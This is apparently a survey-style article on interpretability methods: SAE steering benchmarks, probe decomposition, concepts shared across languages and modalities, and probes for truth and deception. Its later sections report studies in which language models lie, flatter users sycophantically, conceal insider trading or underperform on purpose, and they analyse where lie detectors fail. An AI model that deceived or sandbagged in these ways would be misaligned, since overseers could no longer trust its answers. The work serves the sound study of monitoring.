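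### What the benchmarks compare

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compares ways of steering a model towards a concept. It rates the text on whether it contains the concept, is fluent and follows the instruction, then takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings. In the original results, SAEs did worse than simple supervised methods. Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE part on Gemma-2-9B, leaving out features with an output score below 0.1.

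| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1, a weakly supervised method | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of class means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report an improvement of two to three times, but this is relative to the original scores. Their repetition scored higher than the original even before they removed any features, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the language model that rated the texts was inconsistent. Compared with that repetition, filtering improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. AxBench pairs each concept with a particular feature, so the filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose features were removed, whereas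 the supervised methods had to steer towards every concept. SAE steering evidently works better than the first results suggested, but still far worse than asking for the concept in the prompt.

None of AxBench's three ratings measures specificity. A model steered towards good service could also start praising the food and still get full marks for concept, fluency and instructions. *SAEBench* (2025) comes closer to measuring specificity, because its tests include feature absorption, the removal of spurious correlations and RAVEL, as well as sparse probing and automatic descriptions of features. Tiwari and colleagues say its main lesson is that improvements on unsupervised measures don't reliably carry over to practical tasks. Researchers still use several of SAEBench's measures, for example in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*.

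The evidence on detecting concepts also favours simple methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that probes on SAE features did not outperform logistic regression on 113 classification tasks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) extended the comparison to transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The model's own neurons, with only the most active ones kept, did at least as well as the transcoders in all eight cases, which covered the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The paper cautions that a sparse probe can be accurate even if no feature represents the concept, so these comparisons provide little evidence about whether any single feature is specific.

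### Taking a probe apart

SAEs may be more useful for examining probes than for replacing them. If the decoder directions are d₁, d₂ and so on, the score of a probe with weights w is approximately

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

plus a constant. Each term is one feature's contribution. For a service probe, a large contribution from a food feature would be a reason to test its sensitivity to food.

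Tiwari and colleagues decomposed their truth probe for Gemma-2-9B in this way, while the model was instructed to answer factual questions incorrectly. The features best aligned with the probe were mostly not the ones that affected the answers, partly because alignment, the size of w·d, ignores how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 adds nothing to the score while it is inactive, but one with an alignment of 0.05 and an activation of 40 adds 2. They therefore also used training to select as few features as possible while still reproducing the probe's score, which takes both alignment and activation into account. The table shows the effect of removing 16 features chosen in different ways.

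| Features removed | Answers reversed | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected to reproduce the score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both alignment and effect on the answer | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Sixteen of the SAE's 16,384 features were enough to produce nearly the same effect as removing the probe's whole direction, which reversed 18.1% of answers. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to know what a probe reads, because a person can inspect 16 features. Only three of them were among the 16 best-aligned features, so a researcher who inspected only the best-aligned ones would have missed the other 13.

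It is less clear that these features represent truth. In one test on 800 statements, Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features that ranked high in both alignment and estimated effect. This changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 in the other direction, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. They explain the shift by saying that the features carry evidence for truth. But removing features that merely promote the word "True" would have the same effect, and the ranking by estimated effect was based on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Varying the statements and answers independently would help distinguish the two explanations.

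The results come from one model, one layer and one SAE. The SAE's reconstruction had a normalised squared error of 0.21, and this method can't detect any part of the probe's signal that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

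## Concepts shared across languages and input modalities

A model that processes both pictures and text could have one feature for dogs in photographs and another for dogs in captions, or a single feature for both. A feature cannot be specific to one modality (the channel through which an input arrives) and also respond the same way in all of them. Either kind of feature may or may not be specific to dogs, as four hypothetical features illustrate.

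| Feature | Dog photo | Dog caption | Cat photo | Cat caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog in any form | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A dog in a photo | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any photo | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A feature that responds to dogs in any form but doesn't respond to cats is specific to dogs, even though it isn't specific to either modality. A feature that responds to every photo is specific to one modality but carries no information about dogs. Measuring whether a feature is specific to a modality therefore can't replace a discriminant test.

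### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

The best-known candidates for features that respond to a concept regardless of modality came from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and both turn their input into a vector, called an embedding, in the same space. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined single neurons in the image network. OpenAI's summary of the work describes one that responded to a picture of a spider, a picture of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. OpenAI compares it to a neuron that neuroscientists had found in the human brain, which responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

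All of these inputs reached CLIP's neuron as images. The result shows that the image network can recognize written words, but not that the neuron would respond to typed text. The neuron is also not specific to one concept, since it responds to both spiders and Spider-Man.

Whether a response to writing is a mistake depends on the concept being tracked. A finance neuron in CLIP responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", which is correct if the concept is finance in any form. But the researchers used the same response to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank, and similar attacks often needed only a handwritten label. The researchers also found no neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognise photographs of the city. They suspected that a direction or some more complex structure encoded it.

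### The Modality Dominance Score

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, used both of CLIP's networks. They ran m pairs of images and captions through CLIP and recorded each feature's activation for the image and for the caption. The Modality Dominance Score is the image's average share of the two:

R = (1/m) Σ image activation/(image activation + caption activation)

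A score of 1 means only images activate the feature, and 0 means only captions do. An example with two features and two pairs is enough to show what an intermediate score can leave out.

| Feature | Pair 1 (image, caption) | Pair 2 (image, caption) | Image shares | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6, 0 | 0, 0.3 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |

Feature A and Feature B both get the score of a perfectly balanced feature, although Feature A responds to both halves of each pair and Feature B never does. Feature B might, for example, respond to photographs of dogs and captions about cars.

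Yan and colleagues call a feature image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for all features, text-dominant if it is more than one below, and cross-modal otherwise. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 68% of features will count as cross-modal in any model, so their finding that most features are cross-modal follows partly from these definitions. If half of the features responded only to images (a score of 1) and half only to text (a score of 0), the average and standard deviation would both be 0.5. The cut-offs would then be 0 and 1, and every feature would count as cross-modal because none lies beyond them.

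In CLIP, most features leaned towards text, with a long tail of image features. Features from an SAE were more evenly spread. The examples suggest that a feature dominated by one modality can still respond to a related concept in the other. One text-dominant feature was active for captions about couples embracing, and the images that activated it most were mainly of couples or people dressed in red.

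### Image features and their partners in text

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, reached a different conclusion about how much the modalities share. They trained SAEs on image and caption embeddings from four models, including CLIP. Their modality score is similar to Yan and colleagues' but averages the activations before calculating the image's share. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1, and single-modality features accounted for nearly all of the total activation.

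This result could mean that the features merely encode whether the input is an image. Papadimitriou and colleagues checked this by using each feature's direction to classify inputs as images or text. Many of the most active features classified them well, but a substantial number performed close to chance, so their directions were nearly orthogonal to the difference between images and text.

They explain the apparent contradiction by how an SAE selects its active features. Suppose the reading along a dog direction is 0.52 for photographs of dogs, 0.48 for captions about dogs and about 0 for everything else. If the dog feature activates only at 0.5 or above, it activates for every dog photograph and no dog caption, so its modality score is 1. The direction is still a poor classifier of modality, because most images and captions have nothing to do with dogs, and a linear probe along it would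 give dog photographs and dog captions almost the same score. The modality score of an SAE feature can therefore greatly overstate how much its direction depends on modality.

If separate features handle images and text, something has to connect them. The Bridge Score measures this connection for a feature i on images and a feature j on captions:

B(i, j) = average of [activation of i on an image × activation of j on its caption] × cosine between their directions

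If the average product is 0.1 and the cosine is 0.7, the score is 0.07. The score is zero if the two features are never active on the same pair or if their directions are orthogonal. In one example, an image feature for surfboards was linked to a cluster of related descriptions.

A high score is evidence that two features are related, but they may not represent the same concept. Photographs of surfboards usually come with captions that mention the sea, and related concepts tend to have overlapping directions, so a surfboard feature could have a high score with a feature for waves. The score also rises with how often and how strongly the features are active. To find out whether the feature paired with the surfboard feature also represents surfboards, a researcher would need captions that mention waves but not surfboards.

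The most active of these features were more reproducible than SAE features usually are. Across five SAEs trained with different seeds, the average similarity of matched features was 0.16 for all 4,096 features but 0.92 for the 512 most active, which carried about 99% of the activation.

### The equal-energy test

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, dispute that the connection between images and text runs through single-modality features. They start from what they call the Iso-Energy Assumption. If a concept is truly shared, its feature should have the same energy, meaning the same average squared activation, in both modalities:

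average of f² over images = average of f² over captions

Feature B in the small example fails the equal-energy test because its energies are 0.18 and 0.045. But equal energy alone doesn't show that a feature represents one concept. A feature that is active at 0.6 for photographs of dogs and at 0.6 for captions about cars passes the test if dogs and cars are equally common.

The method they built on this assumption is stricter than the equation. They trained an "aligned" SAE, which gets a small added reward whenever an image and its own caption activate the same features. To check that the reward doesn't create shared features that aren't in the data, they tested it on artificial data with known directions. When each shared concept had a somewhat different direction in each modality, the ordinary and aligned SAEs did equally well. When the directions were identical, the aligned SAE was clearly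 better at recovering which features were in use, though still far from perfect, with an accuracy of 0.52 against 0.29.

They then trained both kinds of SAE on embeddings from six vision-language models. The two reconstructed the embeddings about equally well, but in the aligned SAE, features active in both modalities accounted for more of the similarity between images and their captions. The paper describes the increase as more than tenfold across models, but its figures show an increase of about thirteenfold for the smaller CLIP model and between 1.6- and fourfold for the other five.

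Removing features provides better evidence. When Dhimoïla and colleagues deleted the single-modality features from the aligned SAE, the loss in retrieving the right image or caption was at most 0.021 in five of the models. In the smaller CLIP model, the loss was 0.125, compared with 0.224 for the ordinary SAE. The shared features are therefore nearly enough for retrieval in most of these models.

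These results don't settle which features the models really have, because two dictionaries describe the same embeddings almost equally well, and one of them was trained to share features. The results apply to the SAEs' reconstructions and to models with separate image and text networks. Neither equal energy nor retrieval compares a concept with specific alternatives, so a feature that mixes dogs with grass in both images and text would pass both tests.

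Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, trained a separate SAE on each of 21 encoders instead of learning a common dictionary. For every feature in one encoder, they found the most strongly correlated feature in another, then averaged these correlations, giving more weight to more active features. In the last layers of large encoders, the average was 0.27 between image encoders and 0.25 between text encoders. It was 0.21 from image to text and 0.17 from text to image.

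Joint training didn't guarantee a closer match. SigLIP2's image and text networks, which were trained together, had similarities of 0.15 and 0.06. DINOv2, an image model, and BERT, a language model, had similarities of 0.22 and 0.14, although they were trained separately. The scores also depended on the captions. The average image-to-text similarity fell from 0.21 to 0.12 when the captions were collected from the web instead of written for the images.

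### Grammar and words in several languages

As with modalities, a model may represent a concept such as "plural" once or separately for each language. To look for the neurons involved, researchers have used intrinsic probing. They train a probe that can work with different subsets of a layer's neurons, then search for the small subset that best predicts a grammatical property. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, report evidence of a "cross-lingually entangled notion of morphosyntax", meaning that representations of properties such as gender and number are linked across languages. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022) applies their method to multilingual models, and *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) uses it to study how such links develop during training.

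An overlap in neurons between languages has to be compared with chance, since two random sets of 50 neurons in a layer of 768 share about three on average. Even a large overlap wouldn't prove that the languages share a code. A neuron could be more active for plurals in one language and less active for them in another. It would count toward the overlap, but a probe trained on it in the first language would get the second one wrong. The overlap could also come from a shared confound. Plurals are longer than singulars in many languages, so a neuron that tracks word length could help predict number in all of them.

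In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) edited activations in Llama 2 7B to test whether the model separates language from concept. They gave the model two prompts, each with five examples of word translation. One prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They then inserted the activation from the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt at the same layer.

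The answer was still "lemon" in Chinese at layers 0 to 11, "lemon" in Italian from layer 12 to about 16, and "book" in Italian at later layers. The model had evidently determined the output language before the concept reached that position, and a researcher could change the language without changing the concept.

This result fits two explanations. The model might represent the concept independently of language, or it might have a separate version of "book" for each input language and translate between pairs. To distinguish between these, Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept's activations across several languages and made the model translate the average. This improved the translations, and they found the same in six other models.

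The improvement is stronger evidence of a shared representation than the concept's survival alone would have been. If the codes for five languages were orthogonal, the average would still contain each at a fifth of its strength. The model might still be able to use them, but it would be unlikely to do better than before. If the activations have a common part, averaging keeps it and weakens whatever is specific to one language. Averaging also reduces ambiguity, since a word like the English "spring" can mean a season or a coil, but few other languages use one word for both.

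The common part may not be neutral between languages. Wendler and colleagues found earlier that intermediate layers of such models yield English words before words in the output language. The shared concept could therefore be a representation of the English word, and averaging would not distinguish this from a language-neutral concept. The averaging experiment also covers the translation and definition of single words, so it provides little evidence about a property of whole texts, such as the opinion of the service.

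### Speech and text

In *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models*, Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026) looked for neurons that respond to a language in both speech and text. They had two models translate five languages into English, to keep the output language constant. For each language, they selected the 1,000 neurons that best distinguished it from the others, once for speech and once for text. They then measured how many of the neurons selected for a language in one modality were also selected for any language in the other.

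| Model | Language neurons shared | Random neurons shared |
|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T | 5–7% | 14–15% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 45–47% | 14–16% |

In SeamlessM4T, the neurons that identify languages in speech and those that identify them in text overlapped less than random neurons from the same parts of the network, so the two sets are largely different. In Qwen2-Audio, nearly half were the same, and every shared neuron identified the same language in speech and text. Whether a language feature is independent of modality therefore depends on the model.

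Sharing also depends on what the neurons do. Nakai and colleagues used only speech recognition to find another set of neurons in SeamlessM4T, which affect the language of the output. They pushed the output towards another language by holding these neurons at median values. With neurons selected at the eleventh output token, an average of 81% of the speech recognition output was in the target language's script, compared with 40% when the model only had to repeat written text. Random neurons had almost no effect. The ratio of the text effect to the speech effect averaged 0.49, up from 0.36 for neurons selected at the sixth token.

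This supports a partly shared mechanism, but the edits were crude. In a small manual check at the eleventh token, half of the edited speech-recognition outputs and a fifth of the edited text outputs had become repetitive. All the speech came from one synthesised voice, so the experiment doesn't show that the neurons would behave the same way with natural speech.

### Whether transfer shows a shared concept

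A more direct test is to train a probe in one modality and apply it unchanged in another. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) did this for anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts text, audio and images. They used 25 examples of each emotion in each modality. All six transfers were more accurate than the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy was highest on text, at 55.8% for a probe trained on audio and 56.8% for one trained on images. The drop in accuracy was 26 percentage points larger when changing modality than when moving between two collections of text.

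Most of what transferred was valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), which are more general than the five emotions. When Wang and colleagues removed these two dimensions from the activations, the accuracy of the probe trained on audio fell from 55.8% to 17.6%, about the level of guessing. Knowing only whether an emotion is pleasant and whether it is intense is enough to identify joy, calm and sadness, but not to tell anger from fear. Guessing between those two would give an overall accuracy of 80%, so the observed transfer doesn't require any information specific to one emotion.

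However, valence and arousal are more than confounds, because they are part of the emotion concepts themselves. Removing pleasantness from joy, for example, removes some of the concept. The experiment is good evidence of a shared concept of valence, since valence alone transferred with 85.3% accuracy, but it provides no evidence that the transferred probe can distinguish fear from anger. The pattern replicated only partially in a second model.

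Poor transfer can also be misleading, because a probe can fail on a new modality even when the concept is fully shared. Suppose written reviews have the activation Tu, where u is a unit vector and T is 1 for good service and 0 for bad, and spoken reviews have the activation Tu + g, where g is a constant difference between speech and text. A probe trained on text with weights w = u and a threshold of 0.5 gives spoken reviews a score of T + u·g. If u·g is 0.7, the probe classifies every spoken review as good, so its accuracy is 50% when the classes are balanced. But it still ranks every good review above every bad one, for an AUROC of 1, so only the threshold needs to change.

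Probes trained to be general across modalities may still depend somewhat on modality. *Mixture of Probes* (2026) trained modality-specific and modality-general probes on first-person, third-person and depth views. In a two-dimensional plot, the general probes formed their own cluster, but within it they formed smaller groups by modality. Such plots distort distances, so they can't show how much these differences would affect a concept score.

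Successful transfer rules out only a probe that relies entirely on cues from one modality. Suppose a probe for written reviews responds to both mentions of good service and exclamation marks. Speech has no exclamation marks, so the probe responds only to mentions of good service there and transfers perfectly, even though it still responds to punctuation in text.

A confound present in both modalities is harder to detect. Suppose a service probe is trained on written reviews in which service and food quality are correlated, and it learns the weights u + 0.8v, where u is the service direction and v is the orthogonal food direction. If spoken reviews use the same two directions, the probe's score on them is T + 0.8N plus a constant, where T is 1 for good service and N is 1 for good food. Without noise, the probe's AUROC for service is 1 in both modalities, although its sensitivity to food is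 0.8 in both. Perfect transfer then shows that the model shares its representations of service and food across text and speech, and the probe responds to both concepts in each modality.

The remedy is to run the discriminant test in the new modality too. For the reviews, the researcher would change only the opinion of the food in a spoken review. For emotions, the test would compare fear with anger at similar levels of valence and arousal. With photographs, the researcher should also remove any visible writing, because a probe trained on captions might otherwise transfer by detecting words in the picture.

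## Probes for truth, deception and other hard-to-isolate concepts

Researchers can check the label of a restaurant review by reading the review, but they have no such direct check on whether a language model believes a statement, intends to deceive a user or has recognised a test. Instead, they create a situation that should produce the state, for example by telling the model to lie, and label the activations according to the situation. But the situation can also change the topic, the wording, the instruction or how likely the text is. Researchers also can't confirm that rewording a prompt left the model's belief unchanged, whereas they can reread an edited review to confirm that changing its verdict on the food left its verdict on the service intact.

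### Truth and likelihood

Truth is the easiest of these concepts to label, because the truth of a simple statement doesn't depend on the model. For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote short statements that the LLaMA-2 models very likely had the knowledge to judge. Most followed fixed templates that placed cities in countries ("The city of Tokyo is in Japan"), translated Spanish words or compared numbers. Some versions added "not", and others joined two statements with "and" or "or". They used "truth" to mean only the factuality of such statements, which excluded answers to questions, insincere opinions and wrong answers given on request.

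A probe trained to detect truth could instead track likelihood, since language models learn to predict text and true statements are usually more likely than false ones. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for translations. For negated statements, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. Negated statements can therefore help distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks likelihood.

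Marks and Tegmark compared probes for truth with probes for likelihood. They trained the likelihood probes on nonfactual texts that ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely continuation. When used to classify statements as true or false, these probes did well on translations but worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tend to be false. The truth probes, trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, were more than 95% accurate on translations in the two larger models. These results are good evidence that the models represent something relevant to truth besides likelihood.

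Their steering experiment is less conclusive on this point. They moved the activations of false statements along a probe's direction and measured how far the model came to treat the statements as true, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete change). In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference between class means for statements about cities and their negations gave a direction that scored 0.85, and a direction computed the same way from the likelihood texts scored 0.70. The test used affirmative statements about translations, for which truth and likelihood almost coincide, so it could hardly distinguish the two.

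### Why negation breaks a truth probe

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that an earlier kind of truth probe failed on negated statements. They followed Azaria and Mitchell's method, which trains a small neural network on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, companies and inventions. The table gives the range of accuracy across three layers of LLaMA 30B. Guessing would be right about half the time.

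| Test statements | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after training on some negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

An accuracy of 37% suggests that the probe tracks something whose correlation with truth reverses under negation. Marks and Tegmark propose "close association", like that between Beijing and China. To see how this would work, suppose a statement has the activation h = Tt + Aa, where T is 1 if the statement is true and A is 1 if the two things it mentions are closely associated. The directions t and a are orthogonal, with lengths 1 and 2. For affirmative statements, T and A always agree, so the difference of class means is t + a.

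| Statement | T | A | Score along t + a | Score along t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The probe along t + a ranks the affirmative statements correctly and the negated ones in the wrong order. A probe trained only on negated statements would have the direction t − a. If t has length τ and a has length α, the cosine between the two probes is

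(τ² − α²)/(τ² + α²)

which is −0.6 in this example, 0 if the lengths are equal and 0.6 if t is twice as long as a. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B. Truth separated city statements and their negations in opposite directions in early layers, in orthogonal directions later, and finally in the same direction.

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels the association and leaves t, but adding only a few negations removes little of it. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negations to about 16,000 affirmative statements, which would still leave 0.93a in a difference of class means. This figure applies only loosely to their probes, which had hidden layers, but the small improvement in their table is still only weak evidence against a truth direction in the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that some models have no consistent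 truth direction, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negations.

### Truth and common belief

Negation gives researchers a convenient way to separate truth from likelihood and association, but not from common belief. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers can train and test probes only on statements whose truth is settled, and those are mostly statements that textbooks and most people accept. A probe for "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online" would do as well on them as a probe for truth. To separate truth from common belief, a researcher needs widespread misconceptions and little-known truths, and must also be confident that the model is more accurate about them than most people are. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't make this distinction with their simple statements.

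*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a study of about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, came closer. It tested the probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with some false answers that sound likely, often because they are common misconceptions. Among the probes that generalised well, 94.6% measured something more than likelihood. But in the discussion of the results, the study's author doubted that TruthfulQA could separate truth from what people think, and a commenter objected that some of its answers were out of date or disputed.

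Doing without labels doesn't solve the problem. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on pairs of statements and their negations. If the probe gives the statement a probability p⁺ and its negation p⁻, the loss for the pair is

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. A probe can satisfy both perfectly by detecting the word "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method, their probes mostly did this. In the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and accuracy across training runs was only 50 to 57%. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by normalising the two groups separately, but that didn't work on these statements.

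A probe for "true and commonly believed" would also pass the consistency test on well-known facts. It would fail on an obscure truth, because neither the statement nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. The test can therefore help rule out this alternative, but only if it includes obscure facts.

### Standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for calling something inside a model a belief. Accuracy requires the readout to be right about statements the model should know. Coherence requires readouts for logically related statements to be consistent, and to stay the same when a statement is rephrased. Uniformity requires the same readout method to work across subjects. Use requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. A model can satisfy each standard to some degree.

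They know that a rival concept can meet a single standard. For example, a readout of what is true in some consistent imaginary world would be coherent. They hope that the four standards will work better together, but none of the four is a discriminant test. Tracking what people commonly believe, in every subject, would help a model trained on human writing to predict text, so a readout of common belief that the model uses in this way could do well on all four.

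Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four standards to linear probes. The probes were highly accurate in large models, and steering along their directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and uniformity depended on diverse training data. The results give some support to the view that models have states that function like beliefs, but the standards can't establish that the probes respond to truth and ignore common belief.

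### One truth direction or several

The evidence on whether one direction tracks truth across all subjects looks contradictory. *How well do truth probes generalise?* trained each probe on one of 18 datasets and tested it on the others. In the middle and late layers, 36% of probes reached more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset itself, and the best probe averaged 92.8%. This measure is generous on hard tasks, because if the best probe is only 60% accurate, guessing between two answers scores 83%. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested transfer between seven datasets and found that performance fell substantially for most pairs.

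Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both findings can be correct because models have truth directions of varying generality. They wrote or adapted statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four.

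The same probes almost completely failed on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model answered science and mathematics questions, then answered them again for a user who claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements and true ones counted as lies.

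After the dishonest-person prompt, a probe specific to literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, because it would rate every true statement as honest. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the probe followed neither literal truth nor the user's expectation. The sycophancy labels may be wrong, because a model that defers to a self-described mathematician may have honestly changed its mind. Calling its answer a lie requires evidence of what the model believed after it read the user's claim, but the dataset records only the model's answer from before it read the claim.

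Training also affects how closely sycophancy resembles other falsehoods. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in Llama-70B before chat training, but 0.62 afterward. Ying and colleagues suggest that this difference may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, although the comparison doesn't establish which change causes the other.

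A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that general truth directions exist. That depends on what "general" means. Suppose each domain i had its own truth direction dᵢ, orthogonal to all the others. The readout

w = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …

would still score 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones in every domain, if each direction has length 1. One probe can therefore cover many domains even if they share nothing. Ying and colleagues consider this explanation themselves, partly because steering along the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, whereas most of the domain-specific directions increased it. Success on a domain that the probe never saw is better evidence of a shared concept. The transfer among the five kinds of truth meets that test, but the results for sycophancy don't.

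Including the dishonest-person prompt also changes what the probe has to detect. The joint probe must rate true statements as honest in ordinary text but as dishonest after that prompt, which a probe for literal truth could not do. It must use something that depends on both the statement and the prompt, such as whether the statement is what the user asked for.

Ying and colleagues also found that the angle between two probes is a poor guide to transfer. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in transfer between datasets. A version weighted by the covariance of the test activations explained 98%:

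w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One probe was trained on the test dataset and ranks it almost perfectly, so a second probe whose scores correlate with it is bound to do well too. The close fit is therefore unsurprising, but it shows that nearly orthogonal probe weights are weak evidence for separate concepts of truth.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later ones for reasoning, so comparing two tasks at a single layer could miss a direction they share at different depths. They also found that a simple instruction to judge correctness changed the probes' geometry and how well they generalised.

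### What a deception probe reads

A deception probe must also track whether the model intends to mislead. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* compares probes to police lie detectors, on the grounds that suspects can control their words more easily than their bodily reactions. But police lie detectors measure physical signs of stress, which honest suspects can also show. Similarly, a deception probe could respond to false text or to deception as a subject instead of an intention to mislead. An instruction to lie usually produces all three at once.

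| Reply | False text | Intention to mislead | Deception as a subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie after an instruction to lie | yes | yes | yes |
| Honest mistake | yes | no | no |
| Misleading but true answer | no | yes | no |
| Honest explanation of a common scam | no | no | yes |

Misleading but true answers can test whether a probe detects deception or only false text. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive without stating anything false. A perfect truth probe would rate these answers as true, so it couldn't serve as a general deception detector. Honest mistakes can test whether a probe wrongly flags false statements as deceptive, but a researcher has to know that the model really was mistaken.

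Ying and colleagues tested probes on several strategic deception scenarios from earlier work, including a 2025 study of linear probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In these scenarios, the model has a reason to conceal insider trading, underperform on purpose or lie while playing a role, and the probe scores the model's own replies. Probes trained on plain true and false statements transferred to most of the scenarios. Their training data contained no instructions to deceive, so they can't have relied on one. They most likely detected that the text was false, which doesn't require any representation of an intention to deceive.

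Honest conversations about fraud, lying or undercover work would test whether a probe responds to deception as a subject. None of the datasets that Ying and colleagues describe includes such conversations, though they are easy to collect. The test matters in practice because deployed models regularly discuss these subjects.

Even with every contrast in the table, intention would still be hard to establish. Suppose developers train a model to give false answers whenever a certain phrase appears. The model might be pursuing a goal, or it might have learned a simple reflex. A probe could detect the phrase or the false answers in either case, so its accuracy wouldn't show whether the model had a goal.

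### Lying without an instruction to lie

A deception probe could also do well by recognising the instruction to deceive. In the main lie-detection task of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the researchers told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. This definition sensibly excludes ignorance, but it means that every lie follows an instruction to deceive. Ying and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Long and colleagues, in which probes tracked what the model was told to output rather than what was true.

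To check for this, the audit study also scores its probes on other kinds of lies from the same collection, Liars' Bench. The study has three such settings for Llama, two each for Mistral and Qwen, and one for Gemma. Passing would therefore be much weaker evidence of generality for a Gemma probe than for a Llama probe.

A stricter contrast removes the instruction. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to lie and looked for evidence in their written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. According to a summary of the paper, most existing models trained to lie don't meet that standard. He also prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie for a wide range of reasons. He compared two activation probes with a classifier that used the model's output probabilities and a language model that judged the written reasoning.

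All four detectors did better on prompted lies as the models became more capable, but both activation probes and the probability classifier got much worse on trained-in lies. The best of these three was a new type of probe that uses a follow-up question about whether the model lied. Only the judge of written reasoning remained strong, with an accuracy of 82% averaged over lies and honest replies. That comparison favours the judge, because Cooney selected models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning.

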